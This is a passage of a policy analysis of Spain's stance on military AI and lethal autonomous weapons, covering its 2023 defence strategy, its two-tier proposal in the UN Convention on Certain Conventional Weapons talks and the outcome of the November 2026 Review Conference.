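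The summit produced a declaration, "Pathways to Action", which recommends risk assessments before deployment, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. It places legal and ethical responsibility on states and individuals, and its signatories accept that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Only 35 of the 80 states represented signed it, Ermert reported. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The recommendations do not bind even the signatories. UN representatives also gave the go-ahead for a catalogue of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, which could eventually give Indra a more detailed standard to accept or decline.

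### The November 2026 election

Robles has run the ministry since 2018, so the strategy dates from her time in office. In September 2026 she became the longest-serving defence minister of Spain's democratic era (Diario de León, *Robles, verso suelto del Gobierno, se convierte este martes en la ministra*, 2026). Her government lost the general election of 29 November to the conservative People's Party, which has an absolute majority together with Vox, a party further to the right (Gonzalo, *Reacciones a los resultados de las elecciones generales del 29-N, en directo*, 2026).

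Robles was still acting minister on 6 December, after the election, and expected to remain in office for the Pascua Militar, the armed forces' ceremony with the king in January, according to La Voz de Asturias' *Margarita Robles confirma que recogerá su acta de diputada en el Congreso* (2026). A ministerial resolution does not lapse when a minister leaves, so the 2023 strategy stands until the ministry amends or replaces it. Her successor will inherit both wordings on human control and any detailed rules the ministry has not finished.

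## Spain's position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The ministry's 2023 strategy covers only what Spain buys and uses. Governments have to negotiate rules that also bind other armies, and the main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Spain has said fairly precisely what a text on these weapons should contain, but has been much vaguer about whether it should be legally binding.

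### How one state can block a result

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its limits on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally form a sixth protocol and bind only the states that joined it. The parties hold a review conference about every five years to set their programme of work.

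The states decide by consensus. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it, however many states are in favour. This applies to procedure as well as substance. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would make no accusations against states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia said the confirmation would be "null and void" if they did. Panama complained at the same meeting that states were using consensus as a veto.

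Governments accept this because it keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that the convention contains a way around it. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 states, a negotiating conference must be held, and countries outside the CCW may attend. A military power that opposed the conference could still refuse to join any protocol it produced.

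No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2023, Spain voted for resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views, and it voted for a follow-up a year later. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, the CCW's parties could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

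### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties instructed a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same document. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned their proposals into a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats call it the rolling text. In March 2026 he reminded delegates that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so a government could still strike out in September a paragraph it had accepted in March.

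One of the most disputed passages set out which weapons the text covers. In the March draft, it covered systems that "identify", "select" and "engage" targets. Several delegations regarded identification and selection as separate steps, so In den Bosch had restored the word "identify". A loitering munition identifies a target when its software labels a shape as an armoured vehicle, and selects one when it picks that vehicle rather than the two behind it. The extra word could narrow the text. If a system has to perform all three functions, a munition that chooses among vehicles an operator has already labelled might fall outside it.

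Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was unfinished but a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 states had taken this view, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. However, they had endorsed versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session, and the group then adopted a weaker one.

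Delegations adopted a set of elements on autonomous weapons by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The elements describe the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them and require control and human judgement in their use. They also list measures to reduce risk and affirm that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Under that rule, a munition sent to find armoured vehicles in one valley would have needed a person's permission to search the next valley or add lorries to its target list.

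### What Spain asked for

Spain explained most clearly what it would ban in a July 2022 working paper submitted with Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The seven governments proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also proposed to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, so that armed forces could use them in compliance with humanitarian law. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In Geneva in September 2026, Spain said the approach had been one of its priorities from the beginning.

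The proposed ban is narrow. Few commanders would want a weapon outside any chain of command, and a munition that hunts for targets on its own for 40 minutes, within an area set by its crew, is arguably still under one. If so, states could use it subject to rules, and how much Spain's position would restrain it depends almost entirely on those rules.

Spain spoke in some detail on 2 September 2026, when the expert group discussed how states should test and review autonomous weapons. The United Nations transcript shows that it opposed deleting whole paragraphs at such a late stage. It wanted to keep one, which it called a safeguard, that would oblige states to review a weapon again after a substantial modification. For example, military lawyers might approve a munition that recognises tanks, and a software update might later enable it to recognise pickup trucks, which farmers also drive. The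 update would change the legal question even though the weapon looks the same. Ukraine similarly argued that a duty to review new weapons does not make a duty to review modified ones redundant.

Spain also insisted that the text refer to systems as predictable, explainable and traceable, qualities it called "cornerstones for compliance" with humanitarian law. A delegate from Utrecht University argued for predictability on the grounds that commanders must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, and can do neither unless they can foresee what the weapon will do.

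Spain backed the chair's wording, although terms such as "traceable" have no settled legal meaning. The United Kingdom preferred to refer only to explainability, because engineers generally use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not for tracing a weapon back to the person responsible. Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the terms, since no system is perfectly predictable. Utrecht's delegate suggested replacing traceability with a duty to keep operational logs, which would have been easier to verify.

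Spain lost on both points within three days. France later named reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the adopted report, and Norway said the same of reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable systems. When the preparatory meeting discussed the report the following week, Ireland and Mexico also listed deletions they regretted. Spain listed none and, according to the United Nations transcript, welcomed the description of autonomous weapons, the measures on human judgement and control, the paragraphs on accountability and the two-tier structure.

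That was a generous reading. France and India also found the two-tier structure in the report, but Brazil considered the prohibitions diluted, and Cuba said the two-tier approach had not survived. Spain had told the expert group that it hoped above all for a consensus document, and once it had one, it may have preferred not to reopen the argument.

The same speech is the best evidence on whether Spain wants a binding protocol. Spain asked the Review Conference to endorse the report and decide on "the best possible mandate" within the CCW, adding that events were moving faster than governments. In the same session Austria, Brazil and New Zealand asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil and New Zealand said that the result should be legally binding. Spain did not call for either, and it did not make binding force a condition of its support. It may still want a protocol, since a government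 that does might avoid the word to keep other states in the talks.

Spain also did not ask for a person to approve each strike. Under the adopted elements, people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", in Italy's words, and Spain welcomed this part of the report without reservation. Indirect control would presumably include an operator's decisions before launch. Spain's position in Geneva is therefore looser than the commitment in its 2025 submission on military AI not to delegate the final decision to machines.

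Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, working from an interpreter's English when a delegate spoke Spanish, so their exact wording is not always reliable. The transcript of Spain's speech contains the phrase "provisions and regulations", where the delegate almost certainly meant "prohibitions". The general direction of Spain's remarks is clear enough, but an argument that rests on a single word of the transcript would be weak.

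Requena (2026), in *Roser Martínez*, introduced Martínez to viewers of the public broadcaster RTVE as a professor at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona and a "delegada" (delegate) to the UN for the convention, without saying whom she represented. That title does not show that she represents the Spanish government, so her views are not evidence of its policy. Her university's law faculty took part in the March session through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group that campaigns for strict regulation. One of the faculty's professors attended as an accredited academic observer, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026), and Martínez may well attend on similar terms. Spain's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva, is María Bassols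 Delgado, according to International Gender Champions' *María Bassols Delgado*.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing its committee on autonomous weapons, for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

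Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for words that someone disputes. The treaty's supporters then gave way step by step, in closed meetings that ran into Saturday morning:

- On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework.
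- Later versions replaced the protocol with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States adopted the last version, which gives them two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they have not decided. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Løvold, who clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, also blames the United States for weakening the text. The Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a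 binding ban.

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. This is partly right, because the experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and may now draft the instrument itself. But any state can still veto its content or its adoption, so a government that wants to delay has lost very little of its power to do so.

The result was mixed for Spain. It had asked for the best possible mandate within the CCW, and the talks continue there. But the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which summarized Spain's two-tier approach, disappeared in the last hours. States can still adopt that approach under the new mandate, but its supporters can no longer point to an agreement that the instrument must follow it.

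### Does existing law suffice?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The argument has some force. An army cannot excuse an unlawful attack by saying that software chose the target, and a munition that detects an ambulance and diverts could spare people whom a frightened gunner would kill.

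The weakness is that the existing rules were written for people making decisions, and they set out what an attacker must achieve rather than how. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants doesn't specify how long a munition may search without supervision, how large an area it may cover or what it must do if it loses its radio link. No treaty on armed conflict defines an autonomous weapon, according to *A compilation of materials apparently reflective of states’ views* by HLS PILAC, a Harvard research programme. One army could let a munition search for ten minutes over open desert and another for six hours over a town, and both could sincerely believe they were complying. Austria wants a protocol partly to prevent such differences in national interpretation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly thinks the September report mostly repeats general principles and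 gives developers and users too little operational guidance.

States could supply the detail without a treaty. The United States wants experts to keep working out how existing rules apply, and suggested that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practice. That would be useful, and it might produce better technical rules than a hurried negotiation. But governments can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and they tend to describe their own practice favorably. A binding text would give other states a common standard to hold them to, although it would not guarantee compliance.

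Singapore raised a more serious objection to a treaty at the preparatory meeting. It also hopes for binding rules, but doubts they would be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons did not join. The history of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty led many other countries to destroy their stocks. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A state that gives up a useful weapon will find it hard to keep that promise if its likely enemy still has the weapon. This is a better argument for a carefully limited treaty than for no treaty, since requiring a munition to stay within the area its crew has set would restrict an army much less than banning the munition.

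States also have options beyond accepting or rejecting a treaty. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that states consider more options in private than the public debate suggests. Norway and Switzerland, for example, both want legally binding rules but would accept non-binding measures alongside them.

Spain's position is between those of Russia and the most committed supporters of a treaty. On substance, it is closer to the supporters. Spain has spent three years defending prohibitions, reviews of modified weapons and predictable systems, which suggests that it doesn't consider existing law sufficient. It is more cautious on procedure. In their public remarks in September, Spain and Germany both praised the consensus and looked forward to a new mandate without specifying what it should be. France went a little further and said the mandate could be for negotiations.

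This caution makes sense if the military powers can eventually accept meaningful rules, because a protocol that included those powers would be worth more to Spain than one that did not. The events of 2026 make that look less likely. Consensus keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but in September it also allowed states to remove what Spain had called cornerstones, and in November the prohibitions and restrictions themselves. If the next two years go the same way, Spain's new government will have to choose between the rules its diplomats have asked for and the current forum. Article 8 would let it pursue those rules without leaving the convention if 64 other parties agreed.
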